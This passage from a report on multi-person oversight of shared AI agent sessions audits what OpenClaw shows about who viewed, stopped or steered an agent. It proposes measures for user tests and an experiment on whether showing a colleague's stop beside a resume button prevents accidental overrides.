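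| View | Partly | The sharing list shows who can open a session, but not which results they can open |
| Reach | Partly | The sharing list separates people who can send from those who can only read, but doesn't show what the agent can do for them |
| Action history | Partly | The conversation keeps the messages, but steering can mix several people's input in one turn |
| Artifact history | Not shown | Code changes can credit a session's participants, but a database table has no similar record |
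| Event history | Partly | The conversation shows messages in order, but not exactly when the model read each one |
| Presence history | Not shown | Avatars disappear when people leave, and OpenClaw doesn't record who only watched |
| Location history | Partly | An activity page lists sessions that a person created, owns or contributed to, but not everything they have read |

OpenClaw is best at showing who is there now. At 10:20 Ana could see that Ben had sent the agent something, which might make her curious enough to read the thread. Ben, however, couldn't tell whether she had read his ban. If she had opened the session at 10:07 and left, he would have no way to see that she had been there. Of the three elements OpenClaw doesn't show, gaze and presence history would help him most.

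In July, OpenClaw's documentation described only creators, presence and a way to filter sessions by person. It now also covers assignable owners, participant histories and typing previews, which show much more about who is involved in a session. Linking each action to a person remains difficult, though, and the documentation still calls the attribution of turns "best-effort", as it did in July.

The announcements for Cursor Projects and Delta don't give enough detail for the same comparison. But Khandelwal describes a shared task board in Cursor that would improve on OpenClaw's artifact history. It shows who is doing what and links each task to its proposed code change. A similar board for the database could list the instructions and tool calls that affected each table. Dethlefsen doesn't describe how people in a Delta thread see who else is following it.

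### Recent studies of groups

An audit can establish what an interface displays, but researchers have to watch groups use it to learn whether people notice what it displays. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, cites studies of AI in families, small groups and negotiations.

In the week-long writing study by Lehmann and colleagues, groups could work on a text of their own or write an essay about AI in daily life. After the first three groups, the researchers decided people needed a tour of the editor and gave one to every later group. The groups averaged just over two members, so most were probably pairs. Someone in a pair can often work out who did something by elimination ("it wasn't me"), which doesn't work in a group of three.

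Joshi and Yeh's experiment with shared prompts also used pairs. Neither study tested whether an overseer notices that a colleague has stopped an agent or overridden an instruction.

### Five measures

A user test needs measures that cover both missed information and unwanted interruptions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice an override | Minutes until the affected person can say what changed and who changed it | Averaging only the people who noticed |
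| Correct attribution | Actions traced to the right person, divided by all actions asked about | Leaving out "don't know" answers |
| Conflicts found in time | Conflicts that people identify before the agent acts on them, divided by all conflicts in the test | Ignoring false alarms |
| Corrections undone unknowingly | Corrections that a colleague cancelled without knowing about them, divided by all corrections | Counting deliberate disagreements |
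| Needless interruptions | Notices per person per hour that interrupted work but could have waited | Deciding which ones could have waited after seeing the results |

Researchers who report how quickly people notice an override should also report how many people never notice it. Suppose four of ten people notice an override after one minute and the other six never do. Averaging only the four times gives an excellent result of one minute, even though the display failed most of the group.

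Attribution is hard to score when several instructions influenced the same action. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the agent with a script, so they know which instruction leads to each action.

Judging an oversight interface takes more than one measure. An interface with no notices causes no interruptions, and one that forbids overrides prevents people from unknowingly undoing corrections, but neither would be much use to Ana's team.

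### Testing Ana's resume button

The most urgent question is whether showing Ben's stop beside the resume button prevents Ana's mistake. Each participant could play Ana, while researchers play Ben and Chloe from a script, as in the Palantír experiments. The thread would contain the same messages in every condition, and only the interface's response to the resume button would differ.

| Condition | What happens when the participant presses resume |
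|---|---|
| Thread only | The agent resumes |
| Plain confirmation | The screen asks "Resume the agent?" |
| Ben's stop | The screen says "Ben stopped the agent at 10:10. At 10:05 he wrote: delete nothing until someone has checked the backup. Resume?" |

Any extra click might make people pause and read the thread, so the researchers included a plain confirmation. Without it, they couldn't tell whether Ben's message helped or the delay alone did.

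Participants would first complete a few easy tasks with the agent. The agent would crash during one, so resuming it would be the right choice. In the third condition, the screen would then show that the agent had crashed and that nobody had stopped it. For the main task, participants would give Ana's instruction, do other work while Ben and Chloe wrote to the agent, and then return to find it idle.

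When a participant confirmed that the agent should resume, or simply pressed resume in the first condition, the screen would freeze before anything was deleted. The participant would then answer questions about why the agent had stopped, who had stopped it and what each colleague had told it. Each person would do the main task only once, because anyone who had been caught out would check the thread more carefully the next time.

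The main result would be the share of participants who resumed the agent without knowing about Ben's ban. If this share were 50% with the plain confirmation and 30% with Ben's stop, the researchers would need roughly 90 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With far fewer people, they could easily fail to detect the benefit of a useful display.

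The researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the display. One is that people who see Ben's stop make the mistake about as often as those who see the plain confirmation, since his name and message would then have added little. Another is that they hesitate much longer than the other group after the harmless crash, because the display might be making them wary of resuming at all. It would not count against the display if people read the ban, understand it and resume anyway, because the display has informed them.

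This test covers only what Ana knows. A second test could use teams of three real colleagues and ask each person, during one freeze, what the other two have told the agent and whether they know what that person has told it. The researchers should compare whole teams, because members influence each other. Thirty people in ten teams provide only ten independent results, so this test would need many more participants than the first.
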